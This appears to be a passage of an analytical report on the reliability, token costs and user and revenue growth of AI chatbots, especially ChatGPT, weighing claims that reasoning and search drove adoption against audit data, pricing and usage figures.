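| Model | Reasoning | Responses with a major factual error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 20.6% |
| o3 | Yes | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | No | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 4.8% |

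By this measure o3, the model that best fits Huang's description, was no more reliable than the standard model most people were using. GPT-5 was much more reliable, especially with reasoning. If reasoning and search together made ChatGPT trustworthy, they did so no earlier than the second half of 2025, and even then about one response in 20 had a serious error.

The comparison is a little unfair to o3 if its answers contained more claims. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has an 18% chance. The comparison also relies on a company's figures for its own products, and the two versions of GPT-5 may have differed in more than reasoning.

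A model needs enough knowledge of a subject to search for the right thing, as Artificial Analysis argued when it launched AA-Omniscience, and better search engines won't remove that limit.

### Audits by outsiders

The largest audit of AI answers about news was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded more than 3,000 responses on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

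Reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses. Sourcing problems were the most common: 31% of responses had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attribution. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, mostly because of its sourcing.

The figure for accuracy is less than half of the 45%, which is sometimes quoted as if it were the share of answers that were false. Broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers and use their reporting. But journalists are better placed than most people to notice when an assistant has misreported their own stories.

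The companies said little about the details. Reuters noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had previously called hallucination a problem they were trying to solve, that Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and that Perplexity advertised 93.9% accuracy for its deep research mode. Perplexity's figure comes from SimpleQA, a test of short questions with settled answers. A system can do very well on such questions and still mishandle a news story that has recently changed.

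Deep research reports have more citations than ordinary search chatbots' answers, but not necessarily better ones. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of both kinds of product, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The deep research products were less overconfident than the search chatbots, but many of their statements had no support in the sources they listed, and they tended to give one side of a debate. A reader who checks three links out of 60 could easily miss these problems.

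### Poor and planted pages

A system that draws its answers from the web can repeat the web's errors. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews, one suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, an idea from an old Reddit joke. Google said that many of the strange results came from unusual queries. It also limited the use of satire and of user-generated posts that could give misleading advice.

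Some people plant false pages online. NewsGuard, a company that sells data on misinformation, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to propaganda sites.

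The same figures imply that the chatbots correctly rejected the false claims 65% of the time, up from 51%. The change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA was similar, in that o3 declined to answer less often and was both right and wrong more often.

Researchers disagree about how much planted pages matter to ordinary users. In 2025 NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian sites, about a third of the time. Later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They think chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have written little on a subject. The two results are compatible if NewsGuard chose claims that the network was promoting heavily. In that case, the risk is mainly to users who ask about obscure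 rumours rather than well-covered events.

Most of the products in these audits have since changed models. OpenAI no longer runs the o3 and o4-mini system described in its 2025 card, and ChatGPT now uses GPT-6 models. The 2025 error rates are therefore probably too high for current products on ordinary questions. But a newer model doesn't make an unreliable source more accurate, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% suggests that a model may still guess when its search finds nothing useful.

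## How many tokens an answer uses and what they cost

A search uses tokens whether or not it finds anything, and so does reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Developers pay for both. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's price and adding the results. Leaving discounts aside:

price = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Reasoning counts as output, so 1,000 hidden tokens cost as much as 1,000 tokens of visible answer.

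A rule of thumb gives the computation:

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each active parameter performs per token. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. The rule omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, so it underestimates the total for very long contexts.

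### Pricing the drug question

Suppose the question about the two drugs is 200 tokens long, including the product's standing instructions. A chat model replies in 300 tokens. A reasoning model writes 6,000 hidden tokens and then a 300-token reply. A reasoning model that can search also reads 30,000 tokens of web pages, and its reply is 500 tokens long because it cites them.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list for November 2026 gives $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol. At those rates:

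| Answer | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total tokens | Tokens, relative to chat | Price | Price, relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1 | 0.34 cents | 1 |
| Reasoning | 200 | 6,300 | 6,500 | 13 | 6.34 cents | 19 |
| Grounded reasoning | 30,200 | 6,500 | 36,700 | 73 | 12.54 cents | 37 |

Reasoning raises the price faster than the token count because all the extra tokens are output, which costs five times as much as input. Search raises the token count faster than the price, and the grounded answer uses nearly six times as many tokens as the reasoning answer but costs only twice as much. Computation rises roughly in line with the token count. A model with R1's 37 billion active parameters would need about 37 trillion operations for the chat answer and about 2,700 trillion for the grounded answer.

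These token counts are invented, and real bills include other charges. Anthropic charges for the descriptions of the tools a model may use, since they are part of the input. OpenAI charges a cent for each web search, on top of the tokens.

The choice of model can affect the cost of an answer more than whether the model reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as Sol, so the grounded answer would cost about 50 cents. GPT-6 Luna, the small model that free ChatGPT users get, costs 5 cents per million input tokens and 25 cents per million output tokens at OpenAI's discounted Flex rate. The grounded answer costs about 0.31 cents with Luna at that rate, slightly less than Sol's chat answer at the standard rate.

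### Why input is cheaper, and why agents reread it

By the rule of thumb, an input token takes as much arithmetic as an output token. Output tokens cost more mostly because they use the chips less efficiently. For each pass through the model, a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. One pass can handle thousands of input tokens, so a single fetch serves them all. If the software handles 5,000 at a time, reading 30,200 tokens takes seven passes, while writing 6,500 tokens takes about 6,500 passes. Companies narrow the gap by writing answers for many users in the same pass, but output still uses the hardware less efficiently.

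The table also assumes that the model reads each web page once. In practice, a developer's software often sends a new request after every search, and each request contains the whole context so far. If the context starts with q tokens and each of k searches adds s tokens, then:

total input = (k + 1) × q + s × k × (k + 1) / 2

Suppose the model finds its 30,000 tokens of web pages in ten searches of 3,000 tokens each. The total input is 2,200 + 165,000 = 167,200 tokens, over five times the text the model found. With 20 searches of the same size, the total is 634,200 tokens, so doubling the searches nearly quadruples the input.

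The model's own writing can also add input tokens. Wani and colleagues point out that if an agent keeps what it writes in its context, every later step has to read it. Writing and keeping 600 tokens of reasoning at each of the ten searches would add another 33,000 input tokens. Discarding the reasoning avoids this, but the model may then have to work something out twice.

Caching makes it much cheaper to process the same text again. The company stores the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text. For GPT-6.2 Sol, cached input costs $0.10 per million tokens instead of $2. Storing new input for 30 minutes raises its price to $2.50 per million tokens.

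In the ten-search example, the input costs 33.4 cents without caching. With caching, it costs about 9 cents, of which 7.6 cents is for new text and 1.4 cents is for rereading earlier text. The output still costs 6.5 cents and the searches 10 cents, so caching cuts the total from about 50 cents to about 25. Cached tokens still take up the same space in the context.

### Reasoning is not always the largest part

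Whether reasoning makes up most of the cost depends on the kind of work. Reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost in the single-request benchmark runs that Wani and colleagues collected, and they account for 94.6% in the invented reasoning answer above. They account for only about 48% in the grounded answer, and less than a quarter in the ten-search version with caching.

Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, measured this on a programming task. The models had to write a set of logical rules that a separate program could use to answer questions about pictures and videos. In one version, the model wrote the rules in a single request. In the other, it worked as an agent for up to an hour, reading examples, testing its rules and correcting them. These are some of the average token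 counts, with reasoning included in the output and cached text in the input:

| Model and task | Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, computer-made scenes | One request | 5,732 | 18,492 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5, photographs | One request | 41,589 | 7,432 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5, computer-made scenes | Agent | 2.11 million | 27,100 | 78 |
| GPT-5, photographs | Agent | 7.52 million | 34,800 | 216 |
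| Claude Sonnet 4.6, videos | Agent | 23.86 million | 155,600 | 153 |

The agents' input contained at least 78 times as many tokens as their output, counting both hidden and visible output. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, Claude's 23.86 million input tokens would cost about $48 at the full rate and $2.40 at the cached rate. The output would cost about $1.60, so the input would cost more even at the cached rate.

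More tokens didn't always bring better results. Working as an agent raised GPT-5's score on the computer-generated scenes from 0% to 98.7%. On the photographs, the agent used about 150 times as many tokens as a single request but scored 41.8%, while the single request scored 50.2%. With only three runs of each kind, the lower score on the photographs may be partly chance.

### What 100 trillion tokens show

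The best public evidence for a wider view of how people use these models comes from OpenRouter. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They saw the length, time and model of each request but not its text. They inferred what requests were about from automatic labels on about 0.25% of them.

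A study of OpenRouter's traffic calls the platform a representative lens on how people use language models, which seems too generous. The data leaves out people who use ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run a model on their own machines. Programming grew from about 11% of the tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study period. Among models that anyone can download, more than half of the tokens went to role-play. xAI also gave away one of its coding models for a while, which affected the numbers.

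The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400. Much of the growth in prompt length came from programming, where requests often exceeded 20,000 input tokens. The researchers attribute the longer outputs mostly to reasoning.

The study found that reasoning models' share of all tokens rose from a negligible level in early 2025 to more than half by November. That share counts every token a reasoning model handled, including the user's prompt, so it doesn't show that half of all tokens were reasoning. If a programmer sends 20,000 tokens of code and the model reasons for 50 tokens, all 20,050 count toward the share.

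Reasoning tokens could have made up at most about 6% of the total, based on the study's own averages. An average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, and reasoning tokens are part of the output.

The share could also rise without any change in what users want. When a company replaces a standard model with one that can reason, its customers' requests start to count as reasoning use. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that new releases such as GPT-5 contributed to the shift, but they also take the shift as a sign of what users prefer, and their data can't separate the effect of new releases from that of user preference.

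### The 320-fold rise

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported that the average organisation using its API consumed about 320 times as many reasoning tokens as it had 12 months earlier. The report came out in December 2025, so the comparison starts in late 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models were a few months old and few organisations had built anything on them. OpenAI didn't publish the token count for either date.

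When reasoning tokens start from such a small base, they can multiply many times over while total use grows modestly, so the multiple alone doesn't show how large the increase is. Suppose an organisation used a billion tokens a month, a million of them for reasoning. If its reasoning tokens rose 320-fold and nothing else changed, its total would rise by only 32%. At $10 per million tokens, its monthly spending on reasoning would rise from $10 to $3,200.

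A few very large customers may also have raised the average considerably. Nearly 200 organisations had each processed more than a trillion tokens through the API, while many others were presumably still experimenting.

OpenAI reports that weekly messages in its workplace version of ChatGPT grew about eightfold over roughly the same year. The average worker sent only 30% more messages, so most of the growth came from more people using the product. The 320-fold rise was in a different product, so dividing it by the growth in messages wouldn't give the growth in reasoning per message.

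### Google's totals and Huang's million

In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its services, up from 480 trillion a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). At the company's 2025 conference, he had said the monthly total in 2024 was 9.7 trillion. The monthly total therefore grew nearly 50-fold in the first year, under sevenfold in the second, and about 330-fold over both.

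The latest total is nearly 400,000 tokens a month for every person on Earth. Most are surely tokens that no person reads, such as those in web pages a model summarizes or code an agent rereads. Google doesn't say how many are input, output or reasoning tokens.

Jensen Huang's estimate is far larger. According to NVIDIA's transcript, he said in March 2026 that the computation needed for the work had risen roughly 10,000 times in two years and that usage had "probably" risen 100 times. Multiplying these gives his millionfold increase in computing demand. Huang presented the total as a belief and called it "the feeling that we all have", so it would be unfair to treat it as a measurement, but parts of it can be checked.

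Huang's factor of 10,000 per task is possible if the tasks are different enough. Compared with a 500-token chat answer, it means 5 million tokens. The grounded answer to the drug question reached only 73 times, but Claude's agent runs on the video task used about 24 million tokens each, or 48,000 times as many as the chat answer. This comparison favors Huang's figure because it sets up to an hour of programming against a short reply. Much of the agent's input was probably also cached, and rereading cached text takes far less computation than the rule of thumb implies.

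The bigger problem is that the multiplication works only if the average task now needs 10,000 times as much computation, and most people still ask chatbots to do fairly undemanding tasks. If 1% of tasks needed 10,000 times as much computation and the other 99% stayed the same, the average would rise about 101-fold. With 100 times as much use, total computation would rise about 10,000-fold, which is a hundredth of Huang's figure.

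Google's totals suggest an even lower number. Its tokens rose 330-fold, so for its computation to have risen a millionfold, each token would have to take about 3,000 times as much computation. By the rule of thumb, that would require models with about 3,000 times as many active parameters. But Huang attributed the increase to more tokens, not to much larger models.

Google is only one company, and others that started from less may have grown faster. Huang was also talking about demand, which nobody can measure directly because it includes work that customers would pay for if they could get the chips. But the work that companies carried out can't have grown a millionfold, because even if each chip did 100 times as much, they would have needed 10,000 times as many chips. Nvidia's own order figures only roughly doubled in a year, even though the later figure covered a longer period.

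Huang is right that reasoning, search and especially agents have greatly increased the computation behind AI products. The public totals are consistent with growth by a factor in the hundreds over two years.

### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

What a customer pays for a task depends on the price of a token and the number of tokens used. Prices have fallen, while the number of tokens per task has risen. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a million input tokens cost $10 with Fable 5.1 but $8 with its successor, and the price of a million output tokens fell from $50 to $40. OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

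A 20% cut in token prices lowers the bill for a customer who keeps asking the same kind of question with the same number of tokens. But a customer who moves from chat answers to grounded answers like the one above pays 37 times as much per question, and token prices would have to fall by 97% to cancel that out.

The price of cached input has fallen faster. OpenAI charged $1.00 per million cached tokens for GPT-6 Astra and charges $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a cut of 60%. This lowers the cost of agents most, because so much of their input is text they have already processed.

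OpenAI's Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 Sol costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. The grounded answer would cost about 38 cents at first and 75 cents later. Customers who can wait up to eight hours get 40% off the standard token rates.

These prices are also a poor guide to what the computation costs. Wani and colleagues ran several open models on a server with eight Nvidia chips and estimated the cost per token, including hardware, power and maintenance. For one large Qwen model, the estimate was about 14 cents per million tokens, compared with $3.60 from a cloud service. For other models, the cloud price was as little as twice the estimate. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells servers, and their estimate assumes the machine is busy all the time, so a company that used it for an hour a day would pay far more per token.

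The price per token also doesn't show which model is cheapest for a task. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tested whether models could settle disagreements about phrases such as "the previous dose", which could mean the patient's current dose or an older one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest reasoning effort, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro at low effort scored slightly above 0.942, for about 5% of the cost. The test had only 30 items, built from ten invented cases, so it is weak evidence about the two models in general. But a developer with this task would have wasted a lot of money by raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort instead of switching models.

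### Paying for tokens nobody can see

OpenAI charges developers for reasoning they can't read, but the bill gives a token total. According to an answer in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token reply come to about 3,300 output tokens, with the number of reasoning tokens also listed separately. The total can be slightly higher because the model may generate other tokens that the developer doesn't see.

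Customers can count the tokens in their prompt and the reply, but not those in the reasoning. A summary of the reasoning doesn't help, because its length is a poor guide to the length of the original. About 95% of the bill for the reasoning answer to the drug question is for tokens the customer can't count.

OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* page says that most models and providers on the service return their reasoning, though OpenAI's o-series does not. A customer who gets the full reasoning and has the software that splits text into tokens can check the token count.

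Nothing here suggests that any company has inflated its token counts, and one that did would risk losing customers. But a small error would be very hard to notice. If a company counted 6,600 reasoning tokens instead of 6,000, the drug question would cost 0.6 cents more. The same model's token use can easily vary by more than that between two attempts at one question, so the customer would have no reliable figure to check the bill against. An outside auditor with access to the raw reasoning could check a sample of the counts without publishing the reasoning.

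Customers can't tell from an accurate token count whether they needed all those tokens. A company that charges by the token earns more when its model reasons for longer, although competition limits how much extra reasoning it can bill for. With a flat monthly subscription the incentive reverses, because every extra token costs the company money and brings in no revenue. Developers can partly protect themselves by capping output and tracking the cost of each finished task, including failed attempts. ChatGPT subscribers never see a token count, so they can only notice when an answer is faster or worse than they expected.

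## Whether the shifts drove users and revenue

Most ChatGPT users never see a token count or a bill, so Jensen Huang's claim about growth depends on what brought them to the product. For reasoning and grounding to have caused the growth, it must have sped up after the releases that introduced them, the new users must have used them, and nothing else that happened at the time should explain the growth equally well.

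### Users before and after each release

OpenAI doesn't regularly publish ChatGPT's weekly active user count. Its executives announce round numbers, often at conferences or during funding rounds, so each date below is when they announced a figure, not necessarily when ChatGPT reached it.

| Announced | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous figure | Changes to ChatGPT in between |
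|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | 9 million | Launch, then GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 10 million | GPT-4o for free users |
| December 2024 | 300 million | 31 million | o1-preview and web search for subscribers |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 39 million | Search for all logged-in users, a small reasoning model for free users |
| March 2025 | 500 million | 78 million | A new image generator |
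| August 2025 | 700 million | 48 million | o3 and o4-mini |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 48 million | GPT-5 and its router |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 21 million | Router withdrawn from free users |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 19 million | Images 2.0, a newer image generator |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 70 to 100 million | Unlimited free text chats, GPT-6 |

The last figure comes from Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product work. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT had gone from one billion to 1.2 billion in two months. OpenAI had already referred to more than a billion people in early August, which would make the period three months, so the table gives a range.

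Growth clearly sped up in the autumn of 2024, just after o1-preview came out, and this is the best evidence for Huang's claim. Some of it is what one would expect of any product that people recommend to each other, since 200 million users have more friends to tell than 100 million do. A fairer test is the percentage rate. Between November 2023 and August 2024 ChatGPT grew by about 7.3% a month. At that rate, it would have reached this many users by early August 2025:

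200 million × 1.073^11.2 ≈ 440 million

It had 700 million, so about 260 million users need some further explanation. Something did change, and the question is whether it was reasoning.

Huang's account fits later events less well. By OpenAI's own count, GPT-5 with reasoning and search turned on cut serious errors to about one response in 20. If people had been waiting for an AI they could trust, growth should have been strong over the following year, but it fell to about 20 million users a month between October 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*) but took about seven months longer.

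OpenAI withdrew the router from free users in December 2025, so most of them had less reasoning for much of that time, which is a possible defence of Huang's argument. But ChatGPT gained about 48 million users a month both before the router arrived and in the two months afterwards, although the share of free users on reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%. Two months is a short test, and it includes the start of the school year, when use of ChatGPT tends to pick up anyway, but a large effect ought still to have been visible.

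### How many people used reasoning models

Free users first got a reasoning model on 31 January 2025, when OpenAI let them select the small o3-mini with a button. Six months later, very few of them were using it. Altman's figures from before OpenAI introduced the router allow a rough estimate of how many people used reasoning models in total.

Suppose that 50 million of the 700 million weekly users in August 2025 were subscribers. This is probably too high, since OpenAI reported just over 50 million the following February. Then:

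1% × 650 million + 7% × 50 million = 6.5 million + 3.5 million = 10 million

That is about 1.4% of all users, and 4% of the 260 million that the earlier growth rate doesn't explain. If Altman's figures describe a typical day, the weekly number would be higher. But even 30 million would be only 12% of the unexplained growth, and many of those people must have used ChatGPT before it had a reasoning model.

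So reasoning fails the second condition, at least as a direct cause before August 2025. An indirect effect is harder to rule out. Journalists, programmers and investors were among those who tried o1 and deep research, and their enthusiasm may have led others to try the free version. OpenAI may also have used its reasoning models to improve the standard ones. Either would make reasoning a contributor, but nobody has measured how much it contributed. Huang claimed that people came because the answers had become trustworthy, but most new users were getting answers from GPT-4o, a standard model.

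### Whether search fits better

ChatGPT search has reached many more people since 16 December 2024, when it became available to every logged-in user. ChatGPT can also search automatically, so users don't have to press a button first.

The best evidence on what people did with ChatGPT in this period is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, the researchers sampled 1.58 million messages that adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Software classified 28.3% of the messages as practical guidance, 28.1% as writing and 21.3% as seeking information.

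Seeking information was growing quickly. It rose from 14% of conversations to 24% in the year to July 2025, as Tech Digest reported. Over roughly the same year, messages unrelated to work increased about eightfold and work messages a little over threefold, from a starting point where each made up about half. These numbers are enough to estimate how much of the growth came from people looking things up. For every 100 messages in mid-2024:

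- The total a year later was 50 × 8 + 50 × 3 = 550, a rise of 450.
- Messages seeking information went from 14 to 24% of 550, or 132, a rise of 118.
- If their share had stayed at 14%, there would have been 77 of them, which is 55 fewer.

About a quarter of the growth in messages (118 of 450) came from people seeking information. About an eighth of the growth (55 of 450) came from the shift towards seeking information, beyond what general growth would have brought. That is substantial, but most of the growth came from other uses.

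Even an eighth may be too much to credit to search. Someone who asks why the sky is blue is seeking information, but ChatGPT can answer from its training, and the study's category doesn't show whether it searched the web. The numbers are also counts of messages, so extra questions from existing users raise them as much as questions from new users do.

By November 2026, ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's volume, according to Fry. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data doesn't match that figure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison.

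Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, objects that Fry's figure lacks a baseline. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than five trillion searches a year. A fifth of that is a trillion a year, or about 19 billion a week. The NBER study counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages of every kind in a week of July 2025. ChatGPT has many more users now, so Fry's figure is possible, but a large share of all messages would have to trigger a search. OpenAI may have used a smaller number for Google.

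Even at half that volume, search would be one of the main things people do with ChatGPT, and it is much more likely than reasoning to explain part of the growth since 2025. It doesn't explain the growth in autumn 2024, because free users didn't have it until mid-December. It also supports Huang only in part, because an ordinary model with a search engine can answer most short factual questions, so the part of grounding that probably attracted users didn't need o1.

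### Pictures, free access and price

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, and people filled social media with portraits of themselves in the style of Japanese animated films. Altman said ChatGPT had gained a million users in a single hour. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in the first week or so. Those people were around a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, whereas well under a twentieth used reasoning models months later.

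The table's growth figure of 78 million users a month covers 20 February to 31 March. The image generator was out for only the last week of that period, so it can't explain the whole increase. Rounding may explain some of it, since ChatGPT could have passed 400 million users well before OpenAI said so. Still, the image generator brought in a large number of users within days, and nothing comparable happened with o1 or o3.

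After the next image release, Images 2.0 in April 2026, multimedia rose to 7.8% of messages and became the fastest-growing kind of use, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In Brazil and Colombia it was more than a tenth. Yet total growth that spring and summer was the slowest since 2024, perhaps because most people who wanted to make pictures were already using ChatGPT. By November users were making 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the interview with Fry. The same summary puts the number of people using voice, including dictation, at 250 million a week.

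Free access probably brought ChatGPT more users than any single feature. In April 2024 OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account, and in May it started giving free users GPT-4o, which was far better than the GPT-3.5 they'd had. Growth sped up a few months later, a delay that fits news spreading by word of mouth. Apple also built ChatGPT into Siri in December 2024, but OpenAI has never said how many users that brought.

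The geography of ChatGPT's growth also suggests that reasoning wasn't the main attraction. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that weekly users have grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in Africa and Asia and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. OpenAI mentions its free plan and its cheap Go plan in connection with this growth. Go can explain only the later part, because OpenAI launched it in August 2025, at first only in India, for 399 rupees (under $5) a month. Fast relative growth is also easier from a small base. But most of these users were on plans that gave them little access to reasoning.

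The same data shows that people who joined between October 2025 and May 2026 sent 50% more messages a day after six months than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This suggests a habit that grows as people discover more uses. Better answers may well be one reason they keep coming back, but weekly user counts don't separate why people arrive from why they stay, which weakens this whole analysis.

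The surge in the autumn of 2026 is the hardest to interpret. In August OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats and a Think button, and in October it gave them GPT-6 Luna. Someone who thinks free access drives growth will credit the unlimited chats, while Huang could credit the better model. Knowing how many people press Think would do much to settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't released that figure.

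### The week DeepSeek was first

DeepSeek's app is the strongest evidence outside OpenAI for Huang's argument. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and its free chatbot combined a strong reasoning model with web search. A week later it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, which offered free users no reasoning model at the time.

It is less certain what drew users to DeepSeek. Platformer gave more weight to the price and the surprise that a Chinese company had made it than to the visible reasoning. News coverage must have helped too, especially after 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% and erased nearly $600 billion of its market value. Many investors had concluded that if DeepSeek could train such a good model cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued soon afterwards that they would need more,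 because a reasoning model needs more computation every time it answers. Later spending has mostly proved him right.

People who downloaded the app also didn't necessarily keep using it. ChatGPT grew from 300 million weekly users to 400 million between December and February, so the surge in downloads did it no visible harm. OpenAI released o3-mini to free users 11 days after R1 came out, but by the summer under 1% of them were using a reasoning model. So the public would try reasoning when it was new, free and in the news, but most people who had access to it in ChatGPT didn't use it.

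### Whether revenue follows computing power

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has a different explanation for the company's growth. In Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the claim is that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". The essay gives annualized revenue and computing capacity for three years. The table adds weekly users and the figure for November 2026:

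| Date | Annualized revenue | Capacity (gigawatts) | Revenue per gigawatt | Weekly users | Revenue per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 | $10 billion | 100 million | $20 |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 | $10 billion | 300 million | $20 |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | about 1.9 | about $10.5 billion | about 850 million | about $24 |
| November 2026 | about $50 billion | – | – | 1.2 billion | about $42 |

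The 850 million is an estimate between the figures for October 2025 and February 2026.

Revenue per gigawatt is very steady, but so is revenue per user in the first two years, and a tripling of users would explain a tripling of revenue without any theory about chips. With only three data points, almost anything that grew about threefold a year would appear to drive revenue.

Causation could also run the other way. A company that expects to triple its sales signs contracts for three times as much computing power, and the two then rise together because the company planned it. Friar's essay allows for this. She describes a "flywheel" in which computing power leads to better models, which attract more users, who bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. She also writes that OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears, and that capacity sometimes leads usage and sometimes follows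 it. In a loop like that, computing power and revenue drive each other, and annual totals can't show which effect is stronger.

There is good evidence that a shortage of chips can hold growth back by limiting how many people a company can serve. When the image generator took off in March 2025, Altman said demand was overwhelming OpenAI's chips, and the company delayed the feature for free users and limited its use. Friar believes more computing power would have brought customers and revenue sooner, and for that month, at least, this was surely right. But a chip shortage doesn't explain why people want the product.

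Anthropic's accounts provide a better test of whether revenue rises in step with computing power. The company's filing for its stock market listing reports revenue for each dollar spent on the infrastructure that trains and runs its models. If revenue followed compute, this ratio should stay about the same. It was 0.40 in the first quarter of 2025, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts it at just under 0.70 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

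The amount of computing power was a poor guide to Anthropic's revenue. Judging from its annual total, the company took in about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so it must have spent about $3 billion on computing. Two quarters later, its spending on computing had nearly doubled to $5.6 billion, while its revenue had risen nearly sixfold to $11.6 billion. Cheaper or more efficient computing would explain part of the gap, and so would customers paying more for the same computing time.

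The same filing states twice that customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply. This is compatible with the rising ratio, because a company short of chips could sell more if it had more, but how much it earns from each chip depends on what it sells. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic then bought expensive computing on short contracts, and that this was the main reason it slipped back into an operating loss. These purchases suggest that demand grew before Anthropic had the computing to meet it.

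### People who pay

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew mainly because it had more users. But from the end of 2025 to November 2026, revenue per user rose by about 75%, while weekly users rose by about 40%. Revenue growth therefore came increasingly from paying people and companies, who are a different group from those who made ChatGPT popular.

ChatGPT had over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. By December, more than 100 million of its over 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, according to the same Chinese report, which cites Bloomberg for the newer figures. If the two counts cover the same groups, the paying share rose from about 6.6% to 8.3%.

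Reasoning more plausibly attracted these people. Even before the router, Plus subscribers were at least seven times as likely as free users to use a reasoning model, and OpenAI built its most expensive consumer plan around reasoning. That plan, ChatGPT Pro, went on sale in December 2024 for $200 a month and included a version of o1 that ran for longer before answering. Pro subscribers also got deep research first. In January 2025 Altman said OpenAI was losing money on Pro because people used it much more than expected.

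That shows some customers wanted as much reasoning as they could get, but OpenAI hasn't published the number of Pro subscribers. Every million of them would bring in $2.4 billion a year. For comparison, 50 million people paying $20 a month would bring in $12 billion, more than half of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The true figure must differ, because Go costs less and Pro costs more.

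About three-quarters of Plus subscribers did not use reasoning models even after the router arrived, so most were presumably paying $20 for something else, perhaps higher limits, faster replies or more images.

### Coding agents

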